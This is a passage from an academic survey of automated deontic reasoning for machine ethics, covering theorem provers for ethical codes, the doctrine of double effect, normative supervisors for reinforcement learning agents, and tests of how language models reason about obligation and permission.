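Building a prover for a deontic logic takes a lot of work. Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg (2015), in *Automated Reasoning for Robot Ethics*, avoid this work by translating SDL into description logic, a family of languages for reasoning about classes and relations that already has efficient software. A proposition becomes a class of worlds, and r relates each world to the worlds acceptable from it.

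| SDL | Description logic | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Op | ∀r.p | The worlds from which every acceptable world is in p |
| Pp | ∃r.p | The worlds from which some acceptable world is in p |
| Seriality | ⊤ ⊑ ∃r.⊤ | Every world has an acceptable world |

They rewrite the hospital codes in SDL, relying on Murakami's view that Horty's ought is not essentially different from SDL's. The agent now appears only inside the proposition "R₁ ends life support", so the formulas no longer specify who has the duty to prevent this.

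The formulas that rank the outcomes must hold at the acceptable worlds as well as the actual one, so Furbach and colleagues add a copy of each with O in front. They then ask whether a code is consistent with P¬b, where b is "the best outcome occurs". If the two are inconsistent, they say, the code ensures the best outcome. Their prover, Hyper, confirmed that only the full humane code ensures it. Hyper took 2.596 seconds, and Pellet, a reasoner designed for description logic, took 2.548. Since the example has only a few propositions, much of that time was presumably overhead.

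This proof shows only that the code makes the best outcome obligatory, not that the outcome will occur, so it does not need the premise about stringent obligations. If a code is inconsistent with P¬b, it implies Ob, which means that the best outcome occurs at every acceptable world. However, the actual world may not be acceptable. In the promise model, the borrower keeps her promise at every acceptable world but breaks it at the actual one.

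The translation is still useful for checking whether a large set of norms is consistent. But because the underlying logic is SDL, the answer will sometimes be wrong. A sensible hospital code that includes a rule for what to do after a mistake may come out as inconsistent, as Chisholm's sentences do.

### Intentions and double effect

Some moral principles depend on what an agent intends, which neither SDL nor stit logic can express. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, use a much richer language, the deontic cognitive event calculus. It describes events and their effects over time and has operators for perceiving, knowing, believing, desiring and intending. Its obligation operator is conditional, so O(a, t, φ, χ) means that agent a, at time t, ought in situation φ to make χ the case. The operators get their meaning from rules of inference rather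 than possible worlds.

Two of these rules take the place of the premise about stringent obligations. If an agent ought to do something in a situation, and believes both that it is in that situation and that it has the obligation, then it intends to do it. If it intends to perform an action, it perceives itself performing it. Perception implies knowledge and knowledge implies truth, so an agent always does what it correctly believes it ought to do, and can fail in its duty only through ignorance. The same research group has modelled weakness of will in another dialect of the calculus, so users can change this feature.

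The doctrine of double effect concerns actions with both good and harmful effects. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord give it five conditions:

1. The action is not forbidden.
2. Its benefits exceed its harms by more than a set margin.
3. The agent intends some good effect and no bad one.
4. The bad effects are not a means to the good ones.
5. The agent would rather not have had to act.

The program omits the fifth condition because it requires reasoning about how things might have been. Under the first condition, an action counts as not forbidden when no prohibition can be derived, whereas the hospital robots need a proof that the action is permitted.

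To decide whether a harmful effect is a means to a good one, the program deletes every formula that mentions anything involved in the harm. If the good effect then no longer follows, the harm was a means to it. For example, if someone breaks a window by throwing a stone, the window stays whole once the formulas that mention the stone are deleted.

The test cases are two trolley problems in which a runaway trolley is heading for two people. In one, the agent can switch it to another track, where it will kill a third person. In the other, the agent can stop it only by pushing a third person in front of it. Each action saves two people and kills one, for a net gain of 1, which is above the margin of 0.5. Given an obligation to save the two as a premise, the program derives an intention to save them but no intention to kill. The cases differ only on the fourth condition. When the program deletes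 the third person, switching the trolley still saves the two, but in the pushing case nothing is left to stop the trolley. The doctrine therefore allows the switch and rules out the push, which matches most people's judgements in experiments.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord call their definition of a means "far from perfect" and note that it becomes less intuitive when both effects involve the same object. This is a serious limitation in medicine. Suppose a drug first makes a patient drowsy and then relieves her pain. Deleting every formula that mentions the patient also deletes her relief, so the program treats the drowsiness as a means to the relief and rules out the drug. Yet a doctor who gives a strong painkiller and accepts its side effects is a standard example of permissible double effect.

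The doctrine also requires access to the agent's intentions. In an example from the same paper, two cars each have to hit either a person or a dog, and both hit the dog. One car intends only to spare the person, but the other has learned to like killing dogs. Only the first complies with the doctrine, although the two behave identically. A checker must therefore be able to inspect a system's intentions and prohibitions. A checker that can only ask the system about its intentions has to rely on an honest answer.

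### One prover for many logics

Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre (2019), in *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning*, expect the search for the most suitable deontic logic to remain open for a long time, so their framework, LogiKEy, makes the logic easy to replace. LogiKEy works inside higher-order logic, whose variables can range over properties and functions as well as individuals. Higher-order logic already has mature software, including the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL.

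In LogiKEy, a proposition is a function from worlds to truth values, so "p w" means that p is true at w. The obligation operator of SDL is then an ordinary definition:

O = λp. λw. ∀v (R w v → p v)

The symbol λ introduces the input of a function, here first a proposition p and then a world w. The rest is the truth clause for O in a Kripke model. Once the user adds the assumption that R is serial, Isabelle can prove axiom D.

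Changing the logic means changing the definition. In Åqvist's system E, R v y means that v is at least as good as y:

O(q/p) = λw. ∀v ((p v ∧ ∀y (p y → R v y)) → q v)

The condition on v picks out the optimal p-worlds, and the formula requires q to be true at all of them. The complete encoding is about 30 lines long and covers quantifiers such as "every patient", which the other encodings of deontic logic in this section mostly lack. Benzmüller and others have proved by hand that the encoding is faithful, meaning that a formula is valid in system E exactly when its translation is valid in higher-order logic.

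Researchers can use the software to study the logic itself as well as the norms. Benzmüller and colleagues used an automatic prover to confirm that a transitive ranking validates the axiom of system G. For the converse, the model finder Nitpick produced a counterexample, a ranking that satisfies the axiom but is not transitive.

### Deleting Peter's data

Their main test of norms uses the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. It combines four statements:

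- A company must process personal data lawfully.
- If it has processed the data unlawfully, it must erase them.
- If it has processed the data lawfully, it must keep them, because of a contract with the customer.
- The company has processed Peter's data unlawfully.

These have the structure of Chisholm's puzzle. When Benzmüller and colleagues encoded them in SDL, a prover derived a contradiction within a few milliseconds. Isabelle also proved that the company must erase the data, that it must keep them, and that there is an obligation to kill Mary, who has nothing to do with the case. In system E, Nitpick found a model of the four statements and a countermodel to the obligation to kill Mary. The provers also timed out without deriving a contradiction, but the model is better evidence of consistency, since a prover can time out on a contradictory theory.

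Consistency is not enough to advise the company. Benzmüller and colleagues do not repeat the question about erasing the data in system E. The answer there would be awkward because deontic detachment, as with the surgeon who does not operate, yields the duty that fits the best worlds, which here is to keep Peter's data. To get the right advice, one must ask what the company ought to do *given that* it has processed the data unlawfully, and the answer is the second norm itself.

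### A machine-checked argument for rights

LogiKEy can also check philosophical arguments. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller used it to check Alan Gewirth's argument for human rights. Gewirth held that anyone who acts for a purpose needs freedom and well-being, and is therefore committed to claiming a right to them and to granting every other agent the same right. The formal version combines Carmo and Jones's logic of obligation with a logic of words such as "I" and "now". Isabelle verified every step, and its provers helped find and repair some minor flaws in the argument.

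The verified proof is as useful to critics as to supporters, because it lists everything they would have to accept. For instance, one step moves from an obligation that the agent's freedom and well-being be possible to an obligation that nobody interfere with them. This step relies on an assumption about what interference is, which a sceptic can now dispute directly. Critics can also dispute the choice of logic, since Kjos-Hanssen has shown that some of Carmo and Jones's conditions have absurd consequences, a criticism that Benzmüller and colleagues mention. The Gewirth proof may not depend on the faulty conditions, but checking it in Isabelle cannot settle that question, because the check assumes the logic.

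The software works poorly with some logics. For example, Nitpick can't find counterexamples in one version of stit logic with time, because that logic has only infinite models and Nitpick searches only finite ones.

### Deriving the code from a test

So far, people have supplied the ethical code. Some philosophers hope to derive at least part of it from a formal test, usually one based on Immanuel Kant's demand that people act only on principles that everyone could follow. Powers (2005), in *Deontological Machine Ethics*, considers a machine that classifies actions as forbidden, permissible or obligatory by checking whether the principle behind each is consistent. He warns that on its own the test might forbid only obviously contradictory principles. Adding rules would strengthen the test, but someone would have to choose them.

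In *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, Hooker and Kim reject systems that learn principles from ethicists' judgements, such as Anderson and Anderson's. That system scores how far each option satisfies or violates duties such as benefiting a patient and respecting her autonomy. Hooker and Kim imagine a company that gives false testimony against a manager, who goes to prison for a fraud she did not commit, while 10,000 shareholders each gain one unit of benefit. To reject the false testimony, the system must score the violation of the manager's autonomy at −10,001. With a single shareholder, −2 would be enough. It is hard to see why the wrong done to her should depend on how many people profit from it.

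Their own test starts from the reasons for an action. An action plan has the form C ⇒ A, where the agent takes the reasons C as sufficient for the action A. An agent a may adopt the plan only if the following holds:

◇Poss(C(a) ∧ A(a) ∧ ∀x (C(x) ⇒ A(x)))

Poss means "it is physically possible that", and ◇ means "a can rationally believe that". So a must be able to rationally believe that she could still act for her reasons if everyone with those reasons acted the same way.

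Suppose someone plans to steal a watch because she wants one and can get away with it. If everyone in that position stole, shops would lock their watches away and she could no longer get away with it, so the plan fails. Lying whenever it is convenient also fails, because if everyone did it, nobody would believe the lies.

Hooker and Kim require a plan to state the agent's reasons as generally as accuracy allows. Otherwise, an agent could cheat by describing them narrowly. For example, an ambulance driver who uses his siren to reach a meeting with his boss might list that meeting among his reasons. Such meetings are rare, so the practice could survive if every driver did the same. But if the driver would also use the siren to collect his children on time, his real reason is that punctuality matters to him, and the plan fails.

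This blocks dishonest descriptions but not unusual motives. A thief who steals only from the one shopkeeper who insulted her can describe her reasons truthfully, and her plan passes the test because hardly anyone shares them. Passing is only a necessary condition for an action to be permissible, and Hooker and Kim add others, including one that protects other agents' plans from interference. The test can therefore prove that an action is wrong, but it cannot by itself give the hospital robots the proof they need that an action is permissible.

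The hardest part also lies outside the logic. Applying the formula requires predicting how shops would respond to universal theft, or how a city would respond if all ambulance drivers misused their sirens. A prover can only take these predictions as premises. Choosing an ethical code therefore partly means choosing predictions, although disagreements about predictions may be easier to settle with evidence.

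### Who chooses, and what the machine believes

Bringsjord and colleagues deliberately take no position on which ethical theory is right. Overseers may combine theories, using a utilitarian rule for doses of painkillers and an absolute prohibition on mercy killing. In *A Partially Synthesized Position on the Automation of Machine Ethics*, a more recent paper with Vivek Nallur, Louise Dennis and others, Bringsjord and Govindarajulu describe a four-step procedure. People pick an ethical theory and a code that falls under it, and the next step is to automate the proofs. They add that the doctrine of double effect, which they had automated, is rejected in Confucian ethics, so the choice of theory makes a practical difference.

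Nallur disagrees with them about who should choose and when. He wants a machine to have several principles available and, when they conflict, to follow the one that the people immediately affected prefer. In his example, a robot gives relatives a video link to an elderly person and may follow her into the bedroom. A carer wants access, but she wants privacy. Asking for preferences in advance is sensible where people agree, but these two disagree, so the machine would still need a rule about whose preference counts.

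Bringsjord and colleagues concede that their method cannot help if nobody can state an ethical code. They recommend keeping robots out of life-or-death situations that no clearly expressible principles cover.

A correct proof can also start from false facts. If a hospital database wrongly records that a patient has refused treatment, a robot may prove that withholding the treatment is permitted. Contradictory facts are worse, because in classical logic they imply everything. If two sensors disagreed about a single door, every action would be provably permissible, and requiring a proof would give no protection. In *Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments*, Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021) regard inconsistency as virtually guaranteed when many artificial agents report what they sense. They study how an "adjudicator" agent should weigh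 such reports before it solves an ethical problem. The original method needs some component of this kind, because its three sets of formulas cannot express uncertainty about the facts.

### Broken rules and limited time

Robots that follow the code perfectly will still work with people who do not. Bringsjord and colleagues acknowledge that this is a problem for their method and illustrate it with the surgeon's version of Chisholm's sentences. In 2006 they were still trying to adapt and mechanise a logic that could handle such cases. The conditional operator of the event calculus and LogiKEy's encoding of system E both address the problem.

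In their preface to *Deontic Logic and Normative Systems*, the proceedings of the main conference on deontic logic, Maranhão, Peterson and colleagues (2023) write that deontic paradoxes and conflicting norms "seem to have been overlooked in the machine ethics literature". They refer mainly to attempts to build ethical machines with machine learning, and their complaint is only partly fair to the work on provers. Bringsjord and colleagues discuss Chisholm at length, and the data protection case is an instance of his puzzle. But their hospital codes contain no rule for what to do after a violation, and Furbach and colleagues recommended SDL for ethical codes half a century after Chisholm's paper without mentioning his objection.

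Speed is another difficulty. Bringsjord and colleagues estimated that a code, its background and its setting would together contain no more than about four million formulas, and they cited work showing that programs could already reason over sets of that size quickly enough. But the number of formulas is a poor guide to how long the reasoning takes. The trolley problem with the switch has only 39 formulas, yet simulating it with and without the action took 1.7 seconds. Checking the remaining conditions brought the total to between two and three seconds, which might be too slow to act before a real trolley passed the switch.

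Proving that an action is permitted is difficult partly because of the operators for knowledge and belief. Suppose Moe owns a knife, and a detective knows that the knife's owner is the killer but does not know that Moe is the killer. A prover that treats "knows" as an ordinary predicate will substitute "Moe" for "the knife's owner" and derive a contradiction. Encoding all the rules of the calculus in first-order logic avoids this but can be extremely slow. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord wrote a prover that temporarily replaces each statement about knowledge, belief or obligation with a simple letter, so that nothing can be substituted inside it. The prover alternates between first-order reasoning on the result and the special rules for the operators.

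First-order logic is undecidable, so the search for a proof that doesn't exist may never end, and a robot has to stop searching at some point. If it has found no proof by then, a robot that requires proof that an action is permitted will not act, while one that acts unless it can prove the action is forbidden will go ahead. The first policy is usually safer, but for a robot that controls a ventilator, doing nothing may be the most dangerous option.

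### The programmes in 2025 and 2026

Recent work on these methods has mainly developed the logics and the software. Zafeirakopoulos and Stefaneas (2024), in *Toward Responsible AI*, again propose deontic logic as a framework for designing robots that make choices. In 2025, *A Reduction of Input/Output Logics to SAT* and *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* both translated deontic reasoning into problems for existing solvers, as Furbach and colleagues and LogiKEy had done. The demonstrations described here remain small, and none involves a machine in use. They consist of two robots with one bad option each, two trolley problems, and four statements about data protection.

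Bringsjord and Govindarajulu have much larger ambitions. The last of their four steps is an "ethical OS", an operating system with ethical reasoning built in. In the paper with Nallur and colleagues, they also claim that it is mathematically impossible to automate machine ethics by machine learning alone, because ethical principles consist of statements and have to be applied to circumstances that no past data contain. The premise about statements is plausible for written codes, but it doesn't establish the conclusion. A learned system might apply a principle correctly without storing it as a formula, and whether any system does so reliably has to be tested experimentally.

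LogiKEy's most immediate new task is to recheck Gewirth's argument in a different deontic logic. Kjos-Hanssen's 2026 results strengthen the case against the system in which Fuenmayor and Benzmüller verified it. Because the obligation operator is only a definition, they could replace it with one based on a ranking of worlds and have Isabelle check which steps of the argument still hold.

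## Attaching a deontic logic to a learned system

Provers and model checkers work on formulas and automata, but most AI systems now learn their behaviour from data, and a trained network contains no rules that a prover could process. Researchers usually respond by combining a learned component, which generates a proposed action or argument, with a logical component, which checks the proposal against rules that people have chosen.

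*Mechanical Conscience* (Batzorig, Ganbold and colleagues, 2026) describes several systems of this kind. Ronald Arkin's "ethical governor" suppresses or alters an autonomous weapon's lethal output to keep it within the laws of war. Alan Winfield's "consequence engine" simulates the outcomes of the available actions and filters out the unacceptable ones. A "shield" blocks or corrects any action that would break a specification written in temporal logic. All of them need a description of the situation in the vocabulary of the rules. If that description is wrong, the verdict can be wrong even when the reasoning is correct.

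### A supervisor for Pac-Man

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns how valuable each action is in each state by trying actions and receiving rewards. Its policy is how it chooses actions based on what it has learned. In *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021), Emery Neufeld, Ezio Bartocci, Agata Ciabattoni and Guido Governatori leave the trained policy unchanged and add a module that runs a theorem prover before every move. They tested it on a "vegan" version of the arcade game Pac-Man, in which a norm forbids the player from eating ghosts. Normally, the player earns points by eating ghosts that a power pellet has made vulnerable.

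1. **State in.** Labels describe the current state, such as "there is a vulnerable ghost directly to the north". The supervisor turns them into facts.
2. **Norms in.** It adds the norms, together with rules that connect them to the agent's moves. The norm is about eating but the agent can only move, so one of these rules says that moving onto a vulnerable ghost counts as eating it.
3. **Permitted actions out.** The prover works out which of the available moves comply.
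4. **Choice.** The agent makes the compliant move with the highest learned value.
5. **Least bad action.** If no move complies, the supervisor looks for the one that departs least from the norms.

The last step keeps the agent moving where the hospital robots would have stopped and called for a human.

The prover uses defeasible deontic logic, in which a rule normally supports its conclusion but a stronger rule can override it. A conclusion follows if some applicable rule supports it and every applicable rule against it is weaker than an applicable rule in its favour. Wright's two laws about the stop sign outside a military base conflict. If the law about bases ranks higher, the logic yields only the ban on stopping. If the laws are unranked, it yields neither duty, so a supervisor that allows whatever it cannot prove forbidden would let the car stop or drive on. The conflict does not affect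 conclusions about unrelated matters. Wright's own program would return two rival answers when the laws are unranked.

Conclusions in this logic can also be computed quickly, which matters for a module that has to answer before every move. In the logic's propositional form, finding every conclusion takes time proportional to the size of the rule set, whereas deciding what follows in SDL is PSPACE-complete.

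The supervisor judges one move at a time, so an agent can comply at every step until it reaches a position where every move breaks a norm. Neufeld addressed this in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) by running the same check during training and penalising the agent for each violation. The agent can then learn to avoid such positions, but it weighs the penalties against its other rewards, and forbidden moves are no longer filtered out.

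The labels are the weak point of the design. In Pac-Man, the game supplies the exact position of every ghost. A car has to get the label "pedestrian ahead" from a camera and a second learned system, and the supervisor cannot detect when that system misses someone.

### Obligations of the policy itself

Designers can ask what a whole policy ought to do instead of filtering actions one by one. In *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024) extend the approach they used for highway controllers. Their new logic ranks an agent's options by expected value rather than dominance. A reinforcement learner's model of its environment already contains the probabilities and rewards needed for this ranking.

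They give two algorithms. One checks whether the agent has a given obligation over its whole course of action. The other modifies an existing policy until it meets the obligation. They argue that working with formulas makes the trade-offs easier to see than adjusting the reward, because a designer who changes a reward has to guess what behaviour will result.

They illustrated the algorithms on small grid worlds and on finite models that approximate a neural network's decisions. For a real network, the result therefore applies only to the approximation. If the finite model merges states in which the network behaves differently, the check will not detect the difference. The formulas also need labels for the states, as in Pac-Man.

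### Rules about time and consent

Deontic temporal logic adds operators such as G, "always from now on", to O, P and F. Adedeji, Farayola and colleagues (2026), in *A Computational Ethical Framework for Financial Digital Phenotyping for Mental Health*, use it to specify an AI system that looks for signs of mental illness in people's spending. Unusually high spending can accompany a manic episode, for example. They derived their rules from an ethics review, a data protection assessment and the EU's AI Act:

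- **Valid consent:** O(Valid → (Capable ∧ Informed ∧ Voluntary)).
- **Withdrawal:** O(Withdraw → G¬Valid), where G covers all later times.
- **Use of data:** F((Collect ∨ Use) ∧ ¬Valid).
- **Identifying data:** F(Collect ∧ Identifying ∧ ¬Necessary).
- **Fairness:** O(Responsible → (Fair ∧ BiasMitigated ∧ ¬Discriminate)).

Adedeji and colleagues gave these rules to Z3, a program that searches for an assignment of values that satisfies a set of constraints. Z3 found one, so the rules are consistent. But in that assignment the system collected no data, used none and recorded no withdrawals. They noted this and ran further tests. They described a violation of each rule, such as using data without valid consent, and Z3 found each one impossible. It also found that data collection could meet every requirement.

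These tests can catch a badly typed formula, but they establish little about any real system. Z3 received each obligation as a constraint that must hold. This in effect assumes that whatever is obligatory is true, so any violation contradicts the constraints by definition. A checker for violations has to avoid this assumption, as SDL does.

Two of the formulas also differ from what their authors presumably wanted. Under the withdrawal rule, a participant who leaves the study in March and signs a new consent form in June can never again give valid consent. The fairness rule applies only to systems that count as responsible, and no rule requires a system to be responsible. A system that discriminates against its users therefore satisfies the rule if "Responsible" is false of it. None of the reported tests would reveal either problem, because each test negates a formula the authors had already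 written.

The hardest part is deciding whether the predicates apply. The logic takes as given whether a person has the capacity to consent and whether her consent is voluntary. Adedeji and colleagues concede that deciding the first can require clinical judgement if she has a mental illness, and that the second can depend on her social circumstances.

### Degrees of compliance

Batzorig and colleagues object to judges whose only verdicts are "permitted" and "forbidden". Norms about privacy or fairness can be met to a greater or lesser degree, they argue, and many small departures, each tolerable alone, can add up to an unacceptable course of behaviour. This is a particular risk when several agents act on partial information. They propose a numerical companion to deontic logic. Each norm i gets a function φᵢ, which is zero or positive when the norm is satisfied and negative when it is violated.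 The total deviation of an action u in state x is

Ψ(x, u) = Σ αᵢ max(0, −φᵢ(x, u)),

where αᵢ is the importance of norm i. If the learned policy proposes an action u₀, the filter replaces it with the action u that minimises

‖u − u₀‖² + ηΨ(x, u).

The first term keeps the new action close to the proposal, and η sets the strength of the correction.

Suppose a car's policy proposes 60 km/h where the limit is 50, and φ is 50 minus the speed, with an importance of 1. The filter then lowers the speed by η/2, but never below 50. With η = 20 the car slows to 50, but with η = 10 it slows only to 55 and is still speeding. Batzorig and colleagues describe the correction as the smallest one that restores acceptability, but the formula doesn't guarantee that the result is acceptable. Because the filter can't lower the speed by more than η/2, η = 20 turns a proposal of 80 into 70. The filter works best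 on small violations, and a norm that must never be broken also needs a hard limit.

They also define a "conscience score", the weighted sum of all the φᵢ. This sum can hide violations, because a comfortable margin on safety can outweigh a breach of privacy. Ψ avoids this because satisfied norms contribute zero to it.

There is a good case for grading violations when they differ in severity. A supervisor forced to choose between two forbidden actions needs to know which is worse, and counting broken rules is a crude measure. But deontic logic is less binary than the objection assumes. Hansson's semantics already ranks worlds, which orders violations from better to worse, and a temporal rule can limit a total, such as the grams of pollutant in a river, as well as a single act. Numerical grades add an exchange rate between norms, so someone has to decide how many km/h of speeding equal one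 unauthorised use of personal data, a decision that a code written in formulas does not require.

### Language models as translators

Large language models seem to remove the need for hand-made labels, because they can translate ordinary text into formulas. In this design, the model writes the premises and the conclusion in a formal language, which saves people from formalising each case. A prover then checks whether the conclusion follows from the premises, and so catches invalid inferences that sound plausible.

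Most such systems use first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some", which has no operator for obligation. Farjami, Redondi and Valentino (2026), in *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI*, varied the logic and kept the rest of the pipeline as similar as they could. Each problem has a premise, a hypothesis and an explanation of why the hypothesis follows. The pipeline has four stages:

1. The language model translates all three into formulas and sketches a proof.
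2. The proof assistant Isabelle checks the syntax and tests whether the premises are consistent.
3. Isabelle tries to prove the hypothesis.
4. If the proof fails, the model sees the step that failed and rewrites the explanation. It may do this up to three times.

The four logics were first-order logic, SDL, Åqvist's system E and the logic of Carmo and Jones. All ran in Isabelle through the LogiKEy encodings. The test set had 103 problems, of which 47 were about bioethics and 24 about how words like "must" and "may" relate to one another. The rest covered classical logic, common sense and default assumptions. Farjami and colleagues used GPT-4o and an early DeepSeek model.

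| Logic | Problems solved, DeepSeek | Problems solved, GPT-4o | Syntax errors, DeepSeek | Syntax errors, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order logic | 44 | 41 | 3.9% | 2.9% |
| SDL | 79 | 80 | 7.8% | 1.9% |
| System E | 62 | 53 | 16.5% | 12.6% |
| Carmo and Jones | 63 | 77 | 19.4% | 5.8% |

First-order logic did worst overall, and its successful runs took longest, averaging more than 100 seconds compared with about 60 for SDL. It trailed furthest in bioethics, where it solved seven of the 47 problems with DeepSeek and six with GPT-4o. SDL solved 32 and 36 of them, and Carmo and Jones's logic solved 31 and 39. On the ten common-sense problems, however, first-order logic beat SDL, solving nine and eight compared with seven and five. Farjami and colleagues conclude that the best logic depends on the domain, and that a system might choose its logic to suit the task.

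The comparison changes the translation as well as the logic, though. The first-order version breaks each sentence into events, agents and objects, whereas in the SDL version the model is instructed to use a single letter for a whole action. Proofs with only a few letters are shorter and give formulas fewer ways to mismatch. Some of SDL's advantage may therefore come from the coarser translation rather than the operator O. Testing a first-order version restricted to single letters would have separated the two effects.

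### What the prover does not check

One of the bioethics problems concerns a patient who refuses a simple, life-saving treatment while severely confused by a fever. The premises are that one should respect autonomy and that promoting wellbeing is good. The hypothesis is that the patient ought to get the treatment. Only Carmo and Jones's logic led to a proof, after GPT-4o added that the obligation to provide life-saving treatment "takes precedence" when a refusal is not autonomous.

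That sentence decides the moral question. The pipeline was given the verdict and added a premise strong enough to prove it. Farjami and colleagues say openly that they want to explain verdicts, whatever they are, and making a hidden premise explicit is useful to a human reader, who can then reject it. But a pipeline that may rewrite its premises until the proof succeeds does not provide an independent judgment of an action. The study also doesn't measure how often the pipeline would "explain" a hypothesis that ought to fail, so a high success rate may partly reflect how easy it is to complete a proof by adding a convenient premise.

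The encoding of SDL has a more technical fault. The template that the model fills in has no name for the actual world, and its only way to turn a formula into an axiom is to assert that the formula is true at every world. A fact entered this way is also true at every acceptable world, so from "the patient refuses treatment" Isabelle can prove that the patient ought to refuse it. A broken promise becomes a contradiction, because Op and ¬p cannot both be true at every world when the relation is serial. The fix is simple, since LogiKEy also lets users assert a fact at one named world. It is unclear how many of the solved problems depend on the fault, but it could only have made more hypotheses provable.

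The encoding of Carmo and Jones's logic also includes the conditions that Kjos-Hanssen showed to be faulty, and a prover will use them if they give the shortest proof. When users can change the logic, choosing one by success rate alone is dangerous because an unsound logic proves more.

Isabelle can confirm that a conclusion follows from the formulas, but not that the formulas capture the text's meaning. Farjami and colleagues' account of the fever case shows how translation can change that meaning. In SDL, the model represented "this fact is a reason for treating" by a single letter with no logical link to the obligation to treat. In system E, it started with a conditional obligation, which is a fair translation, but replaced it with a single letter while trying to repair the proof.

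### Reading statutes with tools

Some researchers use "deontic reasoning" more broadly, for any application of written rules to a case. Dou, Jurayj and colleagues (2026), in *DAR*, tested nine models on hard questions about US federal tax, immigration appeals and airline baggage fees, without using deontic formulas or a prover. They compared direct prompting, which puts the whole statute in the prompt, with storing the statute in a file and running the model inside a "harness", a program that lets it search the file, run calculations and continue over many steps.

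The table compares direct prompting with a harness called Terminus-KIRA on two tax tasks. In the first task, the model computes the tax due, and the score is the percentage of exact answers. In the second, it decides whether a statement about a case is correct, and the score is macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and weights the "yes" and "no" classes equally.

| Model | Tax due, direct | Tax due, harness | Yes or no, direct | Yes or no, harness |
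|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 30% | 60% | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5.1 | 54% | 69% | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 53% | 77% | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Kimi K2 | 8% | 23% | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| Qwen3-235B | 32% | 29% | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 37% | 20% | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 25% | 14% | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 34% | 11% | 0.74 | 0.83 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 36% to 54% on the tax due. Dou and colleagues conclude that harnesses help frontier models and harm open-source ones, but their figures support a weaker claim. The open models Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi K2 also improved at computing tax, and Qwen3.5-397B had the highest score of all. On the yes-or-no task, five of the six open models improved and the sixth stayed level, while GPT-5.2 got slightly worse. The harness clearly hurt the open models only on baggage fees, where Qwen3.5-397B fell from 19% to zero and the others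 all ended at 5% or less.

Some of the losses may have been due to slowness, because each attempt had a ten-minute limit and a timeout counted as a wrong answer. Under Terminus-KIRA, about a quarter of the open models' attempts timed out, compared with fewer than 2% for the proprietary models. Most of the harness scores are also multiples of 1/35, which suggests that the tax test has only 35 problems, so a single problem would change a score by almost three points.

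A harness lets the model take more than one pass to find the relevant clause, which matters because statutes define terms and state exceptions far from the rules they affect. But the same model still finds, interprets and applies the clause. It gives an answer without a derivation, so a second program cannot check it line by line. Dou and colleagues advise against letting such systems decide legal or tax matters on their own, with or without a harness.

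### How well models reason about norms unaided

A model that translates rules into logic has to handle "must", "may" and "need not" correctly. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ozeki, Ando et al., 2025) tests this by comparing models' inferences about norms with their inferences of the same form about knowledge. For instance, "obligatory, so permitted" corresponds to "certain, so possible". The models are GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B and Phi-4. One task has 640 normative and 480 epistemic problems with a single premise. Another has 480 syllogisms of each kind, such as "All first-year students must submit assignments; Mia is a first-year student; so Mia must submit assignments".

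Without worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o answered 84% of the normative single-premise problems correctly and 94% of the epistemic ones. Most of this gap comes from three disputed inferences that occur only in the normative problems: free choice, Ross's step from "post the letter" to "post it or burn it", and the corresponding step for permission. On the eight inference patterns that occur in both sets, GPT-4o scored 91% on the normative problems and 94% on the epistemic ones. Its errors were concentrated in three of these eight patterns.

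| Pattern | Normative | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|
| Obligatory, so permitted (certain, so possible) | 57% | 92% |
| Not permitted, so not obligatory (not possible, so not certain) | 100% | 75% |
| Not permitted, so obligatory not to (not possible, so certain not) | 72% | 87% |
| Average of the other five | 99% | 99% |

The first two rows are contrapositives, so anyone who accepts one should accept the other. GPT-4o always accepted that what is not permitted is not obligatory, but it often rejected axiom D, the step from "obligatory" to "permitted".

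The wording explains some of these rejections. In one problem, GPT-4o had to judge whether "You can choose to take care of your health" follows from "You must take care of your health". The expected answer is yes, but GPT-4o replied that "can choose to" implies an option, which the obligation rules out. It is sensible to read the phrase as meaning that an act and its omission are both permitted, and in SDL this does not follow from an obligation. Ozeki and colleagues list "can choose to" as one of five phrases for permission. If all five are equally common, it accounts for at most 20 of the 43 points that GPT-4o lost on this pattern.

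The scoring of the disputed inferences follows common intuition rather than SDL, so free choice counts as valid and the two "or" steps count as invalid. These three patterns make up 160 of the 640 problems, so a program that reasoned perfectly in SDL would score only 75%. GPT-4o gave the expected answer to Ross's inference in 40% of cases, and in 100% once the prompt included one solved example of each pattern. The solved example for Ross's inference used his own sentence about the letter, so the improvement shows that GPT-4o could apply a given answer to similar sentences. Ozeki and colleagues suspect that such gains come from matching surface patterns.

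On syllogisms the order was reversed, with GPT-4o scoring 78% on the normative ones and 63% on the epistemic ones. Worked examples raised these scores to 92% and 84%. The models had most trouble with negation. A typical mistake is to infer, from the premises that all first-year students must submit a paper and that Bob is not a first-year student, that Bob need not submit one. This is invalid because another rule may apply to Bob. It would be reasonable if the stated rules were the only ones, so the models may have been assuming that they were. A translator that makes this assumption without stating it would treat the absence of a rule as a permission.

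Agreement with common sense also affected accuracy. GPT-4o got 94% of the single-premise normative problems right when they agreed with common sense and 72% when they conflicted with it. Ozeki and colleagues report that Phi-4, unlike the other models, did better on the conflicting problems, but they seem to have swapped two figures. In their detailed results, Phi-4 scored 88% on the problems that agreed with common sense and 76% on those that conflicted with it, so all five models show the same bias. For a machine that must apply unfamiliar or unpopular rules, this bias is worse than a uniform error rate.

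### The same model, asked three times

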